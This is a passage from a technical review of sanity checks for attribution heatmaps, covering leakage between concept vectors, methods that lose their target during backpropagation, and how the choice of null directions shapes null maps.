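The authors also chose settings that widened the gap between present and absent classes. They tried different numbers of distractors, similarity cut-offs and brightness thresholds on 20 images, and kept the combination that most improved the scores for present classes relative to absent ones, plus a third measure described below. The evaluation set is far larger than 20 images, so overfitting can't explain all of the improvement. But the uncorrected scores for present classes hardly change between dictionaries whose chosen thresholds differ. This suggests that only the corrected maps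 had a tuned threshold, so some of the improvement may come from the threshold rather than the projection. On MS COCO, which has more crowded photographs, LeGrad on CLIP scored worse on the paper's combined measure after correction with three of the four dictionaries.

The third measure doesn't use the threshold. It combines the two maps for an image into one list of pixels, counts only the object's pixels in the present-class map as correct, and measures how well brightness ranks them above all the others (AUROC, where 50 is chance). The average rose from 70.65 to 75.52. This tests the absent-class map better, because that map should be blank and all its pixels count as incorrect, but the score also rises when only the present-class map improves.

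The proof also assumes that the attribution method is linear, but according to the appendix, CheferCAM and AttentionCAM, another of the five methods, contain ReLUs, and DAAM contains a softmax. The justification given there is that any smooth function is nearly linear for small changes in the query, but the changes here aren't small. Removing one distractor with a cosine of 0.6 turns the query by 37 degrees, and the chosen settings for the Gemini dictionary allowed between 4 and 28 distractors. The gains on non-linear methods are evidence that the correction does something useful, but the proof doesn't explain them.

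The corrected map explains a different score from the model's sheep score, which is the dot product of the image with the whole sheep vector, including the overlap. If the dog's fur raises the model's score, an accurate map of that score should highlight the dog.

Bilgiç and colleagues partly address this by ranking pixels with the corrected map, inserting or deleting them in that order, and tracking the original classification score. A larger gap between the insertion and deletion results means the map highlights pixels the score depends on. With the correction, the gap grew from 3.96 to 5.08 for GradCAM and barely changed for LeGrad (6.60 to 6.59). The corrected maps therefore still highlight pixels that matter to the original score, but the paper gives no separate figures for absent classes.

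### Evidence from second-order attributions

Moeller, Tilli and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Caption-Image Interactions in CLIP models with Second-Order Attributions*, found that a word more often gets negative than positive attribution on the wrong object. This suggests that inherited attribution does not usually dominate, because if it did, the word should tend to get positive attribution on the wrong object as well as the right one.

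Their method attributes CLIP's score to pairs of an image patch and a caption token. It extends integrated gradients to both encoders at once, with a black image and a caption of padding tokens as the baselines. The pair scores add up approximately to the similarity between image and caption. To get a map for "dog" within a longer caption, one adds up the scores of the pairs that involve that word for each patch.

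In COCO photographs with at least two kinds of object, each appearing once, attribution between a word and the box drawn around its own object was positive in 97.1% of cases. Attribution between a word and the box around the other object was negative in 65.6% of cases, and in 70.1% after further training on COCO. So in about two thirds of cases the other object counted as evidence against the word, as in the last row of the dog-and-sheep example.

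The remaining third still matters because Moeller and colleagues often saw positive attribution to the wrong object in scenes whose contents usually go together, such as tennis courts, bathrooms and kitchens. When they examined objects with less than 20% of the positive attribution inside the right box, about half of these failures came from such scenes.

In this experiment, both objects appeared in the caption and the picture. A second experiment, closer to the sheep case, replaced one object in a caption with a plausible but wrong one and measured the attribution to the original object's box. The attribution fell in 95.2% of a hand-made set of 100 COCO pairs and in 74.1% of the pairs in an automatically generated set. But attribution can fall without becoming negative, so "sheep" could get less attribution than "dog" and still highlight the dog.

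The choice of baseline may make these maps cleaner than ordinary CLIP heatmaps. The second-order map, summed over all tokens, is the map for the difference between the caption's vector and the padding caption's vector, so anything the two vectors share cancels. If the padding caption's vector contains some of the component shared by all text, the method removes that part of the leakage without a dictionary.

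### Concept vectors learned from correlated pictures

With text prompts, the overlap is built into the model's text vectors. A concept vector estimated from labelled pictures can also pick up overlap from the choice of pictures. In the CelebA celebrity portraits, beards and neckties often appear together because both are common in pictures of men. A vector fitted to "necktie" alone will therefore tend to overlap with the one for "beard".

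In *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement*, Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2025) fit all the concept vectors jointly and penalize every pair that isn't perpendicular. The penalty is the sum of the squared entries of CCᵀ − I, where C is the matrix whose rows are the vectors and I is the identity matrix. A weight α sets the penalty's strength relative to the ordinary fit.

They drew heatmaps with layer-wise relevance propagation for a VGG16 network trained on CelebA, before and after this correction. The original maps marked the right regions but also others. "Blond hair" and "necktie" rarely occur together, and the map for each showed negative relevance where the other appeared. The inheritance formula predicts this, because a negative cosine produces an inverted copy of the other concept's map. After the correction, the negative patches were much weaker, and each map still marked its own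 concept's region.

These examples were chosen for display, but the paper also includes a case where the source of the overlap is known. The authors stamped a date on 40% of the blond portraits and 0.5% of the others. They then added a white box to half of the stamped pictures and a tenth of the rest. The original "timestamp" map highlighted both the box and the stamp, while the corrected map concentrated on the stamp. The authors also subtracted each vector from the network's activations to stop the network relying on the stamp. Subtracting the original vector sharply reduced the network's accuracy on clean pictures. With the corrected vector, the network performed well on both clean and stamped pictures.

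Perpendicular vectors are easy to produce, so a tidy map after orthogonalisation doesn't prove the concept vector is good. Erogullari and colleagues checked how well each vector still separated pictures with the concept from pictures without it. At moderate α, average accuracy stayed about the same, although it fell for some concepts, and "young" lost the most in the VGG16 test. At very high α, average accuracy dropped drastically because the penalty overrode the fit to the concept labels.

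### When the network responds to an absence

Sometimes a focused map for an absent concept is correct, because the network has learned to use something in the picture as evidence against that concept. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026) call this an encoded absence in *What is Missing?*. A neuron encodes the absence of a concept if adding the concept to the input lowers the neuron's activation.

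Their simplest trained example is a small network that sorts images by whether they contain a green pixel. Every image also has 8 to 12 pixels of other colours. The output for "no green pixel" learned a positive connection to a channel that responds to red and blue, and a negative connection to a channel that responds to green. This output is therefore positive by default, and a green pixel pushes it below zero.

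On an image without green, integrated gradients for the "no green pixel" output highlights the red and blue pixels. These pixels do support the output, but they don't show what the class depends on. The informative map comes from an image that contains a green pixel, where integrated gradients puts strong negative attribution on that pixel. This map is correct, but it looks like a failure by the usual standard for a null check. The target is false of the image, yet the map is sharply focused. Only the sign distinguishes it from a map in which the green pixel supports the class, so a heatmap of absolute values would lose that distinction.

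Hesse and colleagues show that such maps can reveal a real fault in a model. They trained networks on pictures of skin lesions in which every benign case had a synthetic coloured patch beside it, imitating a bias in a real dataset. A standard remedy penalises attribution to the patch in the map for "benign". The resulting network classified patch-free pictures reasonably well, but when they put the patches on the malignant cases, it recognised only 17% of them. Its map for "malignant" on a benign picture had negative attribution on the patch, so the network was still using the patch's absence as a sign of malignancy. Extending the penalty to that map raised recognition of malignant cases with patches to 43%, and average accuracy on patch-free pictures from 77% to 81%, the same as for a network trained without the bias.

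Networks trained on ImageNet also encode absences. For each channel in the last layer before the classifier, a small patch was pasted into a corner of the 100 images that activated the channel most. In VGG19, the patches that activated a channel least lowered the mean activation from 2.98 to 0.94, while random patches lowered it only to 2.68. The effect was smaller in a vision transformer, from −0.14 to −0.24, with random patches accounting for 0.04 of the drop. Some channels that responded to one dog breed were suppressed by features of a similar breed. For example, Leonberger features suppressed a channel important for Border Collies. A tester might choose such a pair of breeds for an off-concept check, and a focused negative map may be the correct result.

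### Telling the explanations apart

A focused map for "sheep" on a picture of a dog can therefore reflect leakage between vectors, real evidence against "sheep", or a faulty method. The sign of the attribution helps but isn't enough to identify the cause, since vectors with a negative cosine leak negative attribution. Hesse and colleagues warn that gradients are noisy, so a negative patch alone doesn't prove that the model encodes the concept's absence.

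Changing the picture is more informative. The tester can replace the dog with background and recompute the sheep score. If the score falls, the dog was raising it, so the map is right about the score and the mistake is in reading the vector as standing only for sheep. If the score rises, the dog was lowering it, and the map should be negative there. If the score barely changes, the map has highlighted something that doesn't affect the score, so the method is wrong. The replacement needs to look natural, because a grey rectangle can itself change the score. The tester can measure this side effect by replacing an equally large piece of background in the same way.

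A vector learned from labelled pictures should also be checked for correlations in those pictures. If removing a necktie raises the "blond hair" score, the network may use neckties as evidence against blond hair, or the vector may have picked up the correlation from the portraits used to fit it. Refitting the vector on portraits in which neckties are equally common among blond and dark-haired people would help distinguish these cases. If the negative patch on the necktie disappears, it came from the choice of pictures.

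## Attribution methods that ignore what they are asked to explain

Semantic leakage originates in the vectors, so even an exact attribution method will reproduce it. A null check can also fail because of the method itself. Some methods lose nearly all information about the target as they propagate scores back to the pixels. Others multiply each score by the pixel's own value, which makes the outline of the image appear in the map for any target.

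### The random-logit test

To test whether a method ignores its target, we can change the target and see whether the map changes. Sixt and colleagues did this with 200 photographs from ImageNet's validation set. For each photograph, they drew one map for the correct class and one for a randomly chosen class, then measured how similar the two were with the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares brightness, contrast and pattern in small windows and equals 1 for identical images.

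Layer-wise relevance propagation with only positive contributions, along with several related methods, scored very close to 1, so asking about the wrong class made almost no difference to their maps. The other methods scored between 0.4 and 0.8.

Even 0.4 is far above the average SSIM of 0.0003 between gradient maps and pure noise in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. Maps for two classes can share this much structure even if the method has no fault, because parts of the image with long contribution vectors are bright for most targets.

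A random class is an off-concept direction rather than a null one, so similar maps may be correct if, for example, the photograph shows one breed of dog and the random class is another. Sixt and colleagues also propagated Gaussian noise vectors, which avoid this problem. They used five per photograph and measured how similar the vectors had become after each layer, which showed where in the network information about the target was being lost.

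### How positive-only rules lose the target

Deep Taylor decomposition and excitation backpropagation also use the positive-only rule. For each layer, the shares of relevance that an upper neuron passes down form one column of a matrix Z. No entry is negative, and each column adds up to 1. Passing relevance down one layer means multiplying by Z, so the map for a starting vector v is Z₁Z₂…Zₙv.

Take a network with two neurons per layer and the same matrix in all three layers:

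Z = [0.8 0.6; 0.2 0.4]

The upper neuron for "dog" passes 80% of its relevance to the first lower neuron and 20% to the second. The neuron for "cat" passes 60% to the first and 40% to the second.

| Starting vector | After 1 layer | After 2 layers | After 3 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog: (1, 0) | (0.8, 0.2) | (0.76, 0.24) | (0.752, 0.248) |
| Cat: (0, 1) | (0.6, 0.4) | (0.72, 0.28) | (0.744, 0.256) |
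| Null: (1, −2) | (−0.4, −0.6) | (−0.68, −0.32) | (−0.736, −0.264) |

Each layer shrinks the gap between the dog and cat maps to a fifth of its previous size. Both maps approach (0.75, 0.25), and the null map approaches (−0.75, −0.25). After rescaling, a viewer could hardly tell the dog and cat maps apart, and the null map would look the same too in a heatmap of absolute values.

The product of the three matrices has columns (0.752, 0.248) and (0.744, 0.256), which are almost parallel. When the columns are exactly parallel, the matrix has rank one and can be written as cγᵀ. Multiplying it by any starting vector v gives c × (γ · v), so the map always has the shape c, and v affects only its brightness and sign.

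The collapse happens because non-negative columns are vectors in the same quadrant, and mixing vectors with non-negative weights always gives a vector between them. Each layer therefore narrows the range of possible directions. If the weights can be negative, a mixture can point outside that range, so the ordinary gradient does not have the same tendency to collapse.

Sixt and colleagues prove that an infinite product of non-negative matrices converges to rank one if the matrices converge to a limit with no zero column and no two perpendicular columns. Real networks have finitely many layers, so the theorem doesn't determine how close their matrix products come to rank one. In a simulation with layer sizes resembling VGG-16's, the vectors became identical up to rounding error after seven multiplications. Even in a real network with six layers, the median cosine between propagated noise vectors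 exceeded 0.999999.

Convolutions slow the collapse because each unit connects to only a small area. A popular compromise applies the positive-only rule in the convolutional layers and a signed rule in the dense layers above them. On VGG-16, changing the target then brightens or dims whole regions but leaves the detail inside each region the same. Such a method could pass a null check based on which region is bright, even though its fine outlines don't depend on the target.

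Other proposed remedies subtract the map for all other classes from the map for the target class. In the example, dog minus cat leaves (0.008, −0.008), which software will rescale to full brightness. The difference does depend on the target, but it is tiny because the two maps nearly cancel, and in a deep network it may be close to rounding error. Sixt and colleagues conclude that subtraction does not fix the underlying problem.

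Their best evidence for the mechanism comes from DeepLIFT, a method that compares activations for the input with those for a reference input. DeepLIFT tracks positive and negative relevance separately but lets each feed into the other through negative weights, and it didn't converge. When they removed that exchange and changed nothing else, DeepLIFT converged.

### Guided backpropagation as image recovery

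Guided backpropagation follows the ordinary gradient backwards but sets negative values to zero at every ReLU. This makes it nonlinear in the direction, so the rank-one argument doesn't apply. Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018) argued earlier, in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, that the method partly reconstructs the input image.

In an untrained network with one convolutional layer of random filters, the gradient of a class score with respect to an image patch is a sum of the filters that the patch activates. Each filter is multiplied by the weight V that connects it to the class. Guided backpropagation keeps only the positive values of V. With many filters, these average to the same positive number for every class, so the sum no longer depends on the class.

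This leaves the average of the filters that respond to the patch. Random filters point in all directions, but those that respond must have a positive dot product with the patch. Their components perpendicular to the patch cancel, so the average points along the patch. Joining the patches gives a copy of the image. With the ordinary gradient, positive and negative values of V also cancel, which leaves noise.

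The copy is good only if the network has enough filters for the size of the patch. For 3 × 3 colour patches, which contain 27 numbers, Nie and colleagues estimate that about a thousand filters keep the error below 0.1. A fully connected network has to average over the whole image. On a 64 × 64 pixel image, a fully connected network with 70,000 hidden neurons reproduced the image less well than a convolutional network with 64 filters.

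Training makes the copy selective. First-layer filters learn to respond to edges, so flat patches disappear, and later layers remove more. The result still doesn't depend on the class, and the paper argues that this is because all neurons in VGG-16's first dense layer produce nearly the same map. Its evidence is weak, because it only shows that two randomly picked neurons had similar weight histograms. Neurons with the same histogram can still connect to different parts of the layer below.

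The experiments are more convincing. Nie and colleagues drew maps for two randomly chosen classes on each of 10,000 ImageNet pictures and found that the distance between the maps was much larger for the ordinary gradient than for guided backpropagation. They also altered a photograph of a panda imperceptibly so that VGG-16 labelled it "busby", a kind of fur hat. The gradient map changed a great deal, while the guided backpropagation map stayed almost the same.

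The ordinary gradient was also much more sensitive to the class in an untrained VGG-16, where the classes mean nothing. A useful map must depend on its target, but that doesn't make the map meaningful, because noise can depend on the target too.

### The alignment account

Guided backpropagation and relevance propagation produce similar maps, but rank-one convergence doesn't cover guided backpropagation, and Nie and colleagues' theorem doesn't cover relevance propagation. Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025) propose a common explanation in *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*. Both methods delete negative terms during the backward pass, and each deletion raises the dot product between the relevance arriving at a layer and that layer's activations.

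For one hidden layer of random weights that point evenly in all directions, they prove that any such method approximately returns the image. Another theorem extends this to deeper networks. If the relevance at a layer already resembles that layer's activations, the relevance passed down will resemble the image more closely than if the layer's relevance had been random. The resemblance grows with each layer, and the result depends more on the activations and less on the vector the tester put in at the top.

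To test this, Zheng and colleagues started with the ordinary gradient in VGG-16 and switched layers one by one, from the top down, to a rule that deletes negative terms. The cosine similarity between map and image rose as they switched more layers. It rose less in the trained network than in an untrained one, as expected, because trained weights fit the theorems' assumptions less well.

Zheng and colleagues also present an experiment against the rank-one account, which they take to predict that no change to the upper layers should affect the maps. Replacing the weights of those layers with random numbers left the maps recognisable, but setting most of the weights to zero destroyed much of the maps' content. However, the account's theorem has conditions that matrices with most of their weights set to zero may not meet. The experiment shows that these maps can depend on the upper layers when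 those layers are drastically damaged, but it doesn't decide between the two explanations.

Another of their results fits both. They started the backward pass from only the largest 10% of a layer's activations, or only the smallest 10% of those above zero. When they started from high layers, either choice produced the original map. Convergence to a fixed shape would produce the same result.

Zheng and colleagues still see value in the maps, which they regard as pictures of the information the model uses rather than as scores for pixels. In trained VGG-16, the maps keep the edges of a bird but lose the leaves and branches, because the background doesn't activate neurons in higher layers. They also fed guided-backpropagation maps back into a classifier as if they were photographs. When the map alone reproduced the classifier's response, the classifier's original prediction was more likely to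 be right.

This is a reasonable defence of the maps as evidence about activations, but not as evidence about a direction. Which edges reach the upper layers depends on the picture and the network, not on whether the tester asks about "bird", "branch" or noise. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy with a reporting checklist, attributes failures of this kind to using a method to answer a question it was not designed for, but it still gives guided backpropagation as its example of a failed sanity check.

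### Multiplication by the input

A method can preserve the target perfectly and still produce an outline unrelated to it. For example, gradient times input gives pixel i the score xᵢgᵢ, where xᵢ is the pixel's value and gᵢ is the gradient at that pixel. If the gradient is noise of equal strength everywhere, the typical absolute score is proportional to |xᵢ|, so the map is a grainy copy of the picture.

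Suppose a white digit covers a fifth of a black image, with white as 1 and black as 0. Draw two unrelated noise gradients and multiply each by the image. Both maps are zero on the background, so they share the digit's outline. The signed maps have an expected correlation of zero. For the absolute maps, with normally distributed noise and a proportion p of white pixels, the correlation is

(2/π)(p − p²) / (p − (2/π)p²)

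For p = 0.2, this is 0.58. A tester who compares absolute maps could conclude that the method ignores its target, even though the gradients are unrelated.

In a linear method, the pixel's value is part of its contribution vector, mᵢ = xᵢ × ∂h/∂xᵢ. The artefact therefore comes from contribution vectors that are long because the pixels are bright, not because of anything the network computed. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) notes that maps from integrated gradients look like a combination of the plain gradient and the photograph. Integrated gradients multiplies by xᵢ − x′ᵢ, the pixel's difference from the baseline, so black pixels always score zero with a black baseline. A simple check is to redraw a null map with a white baseline. If the outline moves from the light areas to the dark ones, the multiplier produced it.

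Without the multiplier, the scores would not add up to the change in the target. Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, recommend drawing the map with and without it. When they randomised an image network's weights, leaving out the multiplier nearly halved the SSIM between the randomised network's map and the original.

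In text, the multiplier made little difference. A word's embedding has no visible outline, and summing the scores over its dimensions lets positive and negative values cancel. Null maps for language models should therefore be less prone to this artefact, at least when each token gets a single summed score.

*A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) proposes a fix that computes maps for all labels and uses a competition among them to remove less relevant pixels. Each score is the gradient multiplied by the pixel's value, which is the same for every label, so differences between labels come from the gradients. But the remaining pixels keep their multiplied scores, so the map can still show the image's outline.

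### Which methods avoid both faults

| Method | Does the target survive the backward pass? | Does the score include the pixel's value? |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient, SmoothGrad | Yes | No |
| Gradient times input, integrated gradients, DeepLIFT | Yes | Yes |
| Positive-only relevance propagation | Barely | Yes |
| Guided backpropagation | Barely | No |
| Grad-CAM | Yes | No, but it includes the last convolutional layer's activations |
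| Occlusion | There is no backward pass | No |

The plain gradient avoids both faults because it keeps negative values at every layer and doesn't multiply by the image. SmoothGrad averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, so it avoids them too. Grad-CAM uses the true gradient and stops before the pixels, but it still favors positions with large activations. Occlusion hides one patch at a time and records how the target changes, so every score depends directly on the target.

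These methods can still pick up the picture's structure in other ways. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* analyzes a network with a single 3 × 3 filter, a ReLU and a sum. The gradient at a pixel depends only on which of the nine surrounding units are active. In a flat area, the units are either all active or all inactive, so the gradient is constant. Near an edge, the mix of active and inactive units changes, so the edge shows up in the map.

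LIME and KernelSHAP vary segments of the image and fit a simple model to the network's outputs. Because the segments come from the image, every map of that image follows the same borders. *Playing the network backward* (2026) reports that the two methods' maps kept a correlation of about 0.86 in edge directions even with the network's weights fully randomised.

### When to blame the method

If the maps for a concept and a null direction look nearly identical, the tester has to rule out two other causes before blaming the method. The concept and null vectors may overlap, or some parts may have long contribution vectors.

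Overlap is easy to check by computing the cosine. The cosine is close to zero for a random direction in a wide layer, so leakage can't explain much of the resemblance in that case. Leakage is a serious possibility for off-concept directions, including the random classes in the random-logit test.

Long contributions can make maps for unrelated directions bright in the same places, so the tester should compare signed maps before any rescaling. In the earlier four-part example, the null directions (½, ½, −½, ½) and (½, −½, ½, ½) give the maps (2, ½, −½, ½) and (2, −½, ½, ½). The absolute maps are identical, but neither signed map is a multiple of the other. If a method has converged to rank one, its signed maps for practically any two directions are multiples of each other.

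Proportional signed maps still don't prove that a method ignores the direction it is asked to explain, because the layer's real contributions may be parallel. The tester can settle this by applying a method that preserves the target, such as occlusion, to the same image and directions. If the occlusion maps change with the direction and the suspect method's maps don't, the fault is in the suspect method. If neither set of maps changes, the cause is probably in the network or the vectors.

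Class scores can also share a component, as CLIP's class vectors do. *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020) shows that adding the same function of the input to every logit leaves the predictions unchanged. This function can make the maps for different classes look alike, even when the maps are exact. Using the difference between two logits as the target cancels the shared function.

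The evidence against positive-only rules meets this standard, because the DeepLIFT experiment held the network fixed and changed only the backward rule.

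## How to choose the null directions

Once a tester has ruled out a faulty method, the result of a null check depends on which null directions they compare with the concept vector. An ideal null direction would lack the concept but otherwise resemble the concept vector. No family of directions meets both conditions, so each family tests something different.

For a method that is linear in the direction, we can write down how the choice of family shapes the null maps. If mᵢ is the contribution vector of part i, the average squared score of that part over a family is

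mᵢᵀ C mᵢ

where C is the average of the matrix vvᵀ over the family's directions v. This matrix records how much weight the family puts on each direction in activation space. If every direction is equally likely, C is the identity matrix divided by d, which gives the ‖mᵢ‖²/d derived earlier. Other families favour some directions over others, and parts whose contributions lie along the favoured directions come out brighter in the null maps.

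Much of the evidence about null families comes from studies that didn't draw attribution maps. *SteerCheck* and *Reducing Logprob Without Causal Verification* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) added directions to language models' activations, and Henry removed directions from them. These studies' choices of comparison carry over to attribution maps, but their results don't, because a direction can change a model's output a great deal and still have a faint or scattered map on a particular input.

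### Isotropic directions

An isotropic direction is a vector of d independent draws from a normal distribution, divided by its length. It requires no data and matches the concept vector only in length. It tests whether almost any direction would have produced the same map.

Henry compares removing a concept direction with removing each of ten random isotropic directions, for 472 combinations of a model and a concept. In every combination, removing the concept direction reduced the separation between texts with and without the concept more than removing any of the random ones did. The 472 exclude 21 combinations, mostly from GPT-2 models, in which removing the concept direction didn't reduce the separation. The result rules out the explanation that removing any direction would have had the same effect.

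A direction can beat any number of isotropic vectors and still represent something other than its label suggests. Human raters found that for three of the 17 concepts, many of the negative examples expressed the opposite of the concept rather than its absence. The "moral valence" direction, for example, came from a contrast with morally bad passages instead of neutral ones.

An isotropic null also can't test a claim about the layer. Henry removed each concept's direction at two layers, one just after the direction had stopped rotating from layer to layer and one where separation peaked. The later layer gave the better result in 69.2% of cases. It did better than other layers at a similar depth only 53.3% of the time, about what chance would give. The random directions could not have revealed this, because both sides of the comparison used concept directions.

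Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, used isotropic directions to support a stronger conclusion. They added a concept vector to a model's activations at one of ten token positions and asked the model which position had changed. LLaMA-3.1-8B picked the right position in 71.63% of trials with digits as position labels, but in only 6.71% when an isotropic vector of the same length replaced the concept vector. They conclude that the model responds to the concept vector itself and not merely to a disturbance.

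This may be right, but the two groups of vectors differ in other ways. Zou and colleagues kept the 300 words whose vectors worked best in a screening of the model's English vocabulary, and tuned the layer and strength on concept vectors, but they didn't select among the random directions. An isotropic direction also lies mostly along directions in which activations hardly vary, so the model may respond to vectors that resemble its usual activations, whatever concept they represent.

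### Directions within the main activation subspace

To test that explanation, the tester can draw null directions from the subspace where activations do vary. Principal component analysis finds the perpendicular directions along which a set of activations varies most. The tester keeps the top k of these, adds them up with random normal weights, and rescales the sum to unit length. *SteerCheck* used k = 8. The resulting nulls lie within the layer's dominant subspace, so the tester can check whether the concept's map differs from the map of any other high-variance direction.

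In the earlier four-part example, only part 2 expresses the concept. If the layer's activations vary mainly along the first two axes, directions drawn within that plane give average squared scores of 8, ½, 0 and 0 for the four parts, compared with 4, ¼, ¼ and ¼ for isotropic directions. Part 2 now stands out from parts 3 and 4 in a null map because the plane contains the concept's axis.

The main weakness of this family is that the subspace may well include the concept, since a concept that matters to the network probably accounts for much of the layer's variation. If the concept vector lies entirely inside a subspace of k dimensions, a random direction in that subspace has a typical cosine of 1/√k with it, or 0.35 for k = 8. *SteerCheck* measured 0.34, which implies that about 95% of its steering vector's length lay inside the subspace.

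A larger k reduces the overlap (to at most 0.1 for k = 100) but brings in directions with less and less variance. The tester can avoid choosing k by summing a large set of mean-subtracted activations with random normal weights, which favours each direction in proportion to its variance. Neither version involves fitting, so neither can rule out that the fitting procedure produced the focus.

### Concept vectors trained on two random example sets

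To include the fitting step in the check, the tester can train the same classifier to separate two random sets of inputs that have no systematic difference and are the same sizes as the real concept set and its counterpart. *Explaining Explainability* (Nicolson, Schut and colleagues, 2024) calls the result a random CAV, and uses "random direction" for one drawn without any examples. A random CAV preserves the sample size, the classifier's settings and the natural variation of the activations. It tests whether the procedure would have produced a similar map from sampling noise.

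This null adds little to the previous one if the procedure is a difference of means. The difference between the means of two large random sets is close to a normal vector with the same covariance as the activations, and so is the random weighted sum. The extra work is useful mainly for trained probes, whose vectors also depend on the loss function and regularisation.

Kim and colleagues introduced a related significance test with their method, TCAV. The TCAV score is the share of a class's pictures for which a small step along the concept vector raises the class score. If the score for "striped" and "zebra" is 0.9, a small step towards "striped" raises the zebra score in 90% of zebra pictures. A vector unrelated to the class should score around 0.5.

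The test retrains the concept vector, typically 500 times, with the same concept pictures and a new random set each time. A two-sided t-test then checks whether the mean score differs from 0.5. In one layer of GoogLeNet, an image classifier, the concept "dotted" scored high for zebras, and the test correctly excluded it.

This original version compares the concept with a fixed number, whereas Nicolson and colleagues compare it with random vectors. They train 30 vectors per concept, train the null vectors on pairs of random sets, and test whether the two groups have the same mean score. The null mean is often very close to 0.5, so the two versions will often agree, but it is safer to measure the null mean than to assume that value.

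Under both versions, a meaningless concept can test as significant, because the concept pictures stay the same in every run. Suppose the "concept" set were just 50 random photographs. All the vectors trained on it would share the accidents of those photographs. If the vectors were differences of means and the sets were equal in size, the vectors from any two runs would have an average cosine of about ½. Their scores could therefore fall consistently on one side of 0.5, and with 500 runs a t-test would detect even a tiny shift.

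A stricter test would be to build many random "concept" sets, put each one through all the retraining, and see where the real concept's average falls among theirs. Likewise, if the tester averages a concept's attribution map over 30 retrained vectors, each null map should be an average over 30 vectors that share one random "concept" set.

Even this stricter null can't show that a vector represents the intended concept, because a concept set differs from random photographs in many ways. When Kim and colleagues sorted pictures of stripes by a vector trained on photographs of CEOs, the top three were pinstripes, presumably because of suits and ties. A "CEO" map that highlights a pinstriped jacket would easily pass a comparison with maps from random sets. Choosing the negative examples more carefully helps. Kim and colleagues also train "striped" against dotted and meshed textures, so that the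 vector excludes whatever all textures have in common. In a skin-cancer application, Nicolson and colleagues found that the choice of negative examples substantially affected what a concept vector meant.

### Shuffled labels and flipped signs

Instead of collecting random examples, the tester can scramble the labels on the concept's own examples. For a probe, this means shuffling the "striped" and "not striped" labels among the pictures and retraining. If the examples come in pairs, such as versions of a sentence with and without the concept, the tester takes the difference in activation for each pair, flips the sign of each difference at random, and averages the results. Both methods keep the examples and the fitting procedure the same, so they test whether the labels contributed anything.

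Randomizing the signs can still give a direction close to the concept, because the concept is still in the examples. Suppose there are 100 pairs, and each difference has a component of length 1 along the concept and another of length 1 in a direction of its own. With the correct signs, the concept components add up and the individual ones mostly cancel, so the average has a length of 1 along the concept and only 0.1 elsewhere. With random signs, both lengths are about 0.1, so rescaling the average to unit length gives a vector with a typical cosine of about 0.7 with the concept. With 10,000 pairs, both lengths fall to about 0.01, and the cosine is still about 0.7.

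*SteerCheck* gives a general approximation for this overlap. If dᵢ is the difference for pair i and u is the unit vector along the average difference, the typical size of the cosine between a sign-flipped vector and the real one is

A = rms(dᵢ · u) / rms(‖dᵢ‖)

where rms is the root mean square over the pairs. In the example, A is 1/√2, or about 0.71. The number of pairs doesn't appear in the formula, so collecting more data won't reduce the overlap.

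The paper's main experiment used a vector, derived from 128 pairs of examples at one layer, that was meant to make the language model Qwen3-14B less inclined to agree with users who are wrong. The experiment also used 320 directions from each of three null families, scaled so that every direction disturbed the model's output on unrelated prompts by about the same amount. The real vector shifted the model's preference between two answers by 4.23 on average.

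| Null family | 95th percentile of effect | Stronger than the real vector | Typical cosine with the real vector | Cosine of at least 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isotropic | 2.35 | 0 of 320 | 0.01 | 0% |
| Top eight components | 3.84 | 0 of 320 | 0.34 | 7.8% |
| Sign-flipped | 4.12 | 4 of 320 | 0.58 | 25.3% |

The real vector passed against the isotropic and subspace directions but narrowly missed the preregistered threshold against the sign-flipped ones. All four directions that beat it had cosines between 0.80 and 0.93 with it, so they were nearly copies of it. Across the sign-flipped family, the effect almost always rose with the cosine (rank correlation 0.94).

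The statistical test is still valid despite this overlap, because it assumes only that the real vector would be one more draw from the sign-flipped family if the labels within each pair were arbitrary. But if the real vector doesn't stand out, that is only weak evidence that its effect has nothing to do with the concept, because the comparison group included near-copies of it.

The overlap was also large elsewhere, with typical cosines from 0.44 to 0.92 across 21 combinations of dataset and layer. All 21 came from two related series of Qwen models, though, and the link between cosine and effect is based on one behaviour at one layer of one model. The paper's main evidence concerns one behaviour and one selected layer per model, and the cosines were measured only after the test results had been seen.

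We can work out the consequence for attribution maps from the inheritance formula alone. A null direction with a cosine of 0.87 or −0.87 with the concept inherits the concept's map, or an inverted copy of it, at 87% strength. About one in ten of *SteerCheck*'s sign-flipped directions had a cosine at least this far from zero. A tester who drew maps for them would see some "null" maps focused on the concept and might wrongly blame the method.

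Balancing the signs should reduce the problem. In a later experiment, *SteerCheck* gave eight positive and eight negative signs to each block of 16 pairs. In the 100-pair example, giving half the pairs each sign would cancel the concept component, because it is the same in every pair. In real data it varies between pairs, so some of it will remain. The published cosines don't apply to this balanced design, so anyone using it should recompute them, which requires only the stored activations.

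### Other features from the same dictionary

Some concept directions come from a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to rebuild each activation as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large learned dictionary. A natural null for one feature is a random selection of others from the same dictionary. These are also learned directions that help to rebuild real activations, so the comparison tests whether the chosen feature is special among features.

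Lee and colleagues trained such dictionaries for three language models fine-tuned on synthetic medical notes. They looked for features whose suppression would stop a model from revealing private details such as patients' names. Their first controls were isotropic directions of matched strength. They worried that these controls might disrupt the model for reasons unrelated to privacy, because isotropic directions lie almost entirely outside the region that activations occupy. So they added 20 random features from the same dictionary, applied at the same positions and strength.

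The table gives the change in the log-probability of the patient's name for the four cases tested this way. More negative numbers mean stronger suppression.

| Model and layer | Chosen feature | Isotropic average | Dictionary average | Dictionary features stronger than the chosen one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, layer 16 | −1.06 | −0.001 | −0.007 | 0 of 20 |
| Qwen, layer 18 | −1.38 | −0.88 | −1.04 | 2 of 20 |
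| Llama, layer 8 | −4.57 | −1.97 | −6.60 | 14 of 20 |
| Gemma, layer 20 | −2.80 | −7.52 | −9.10 | 20 of 20 |

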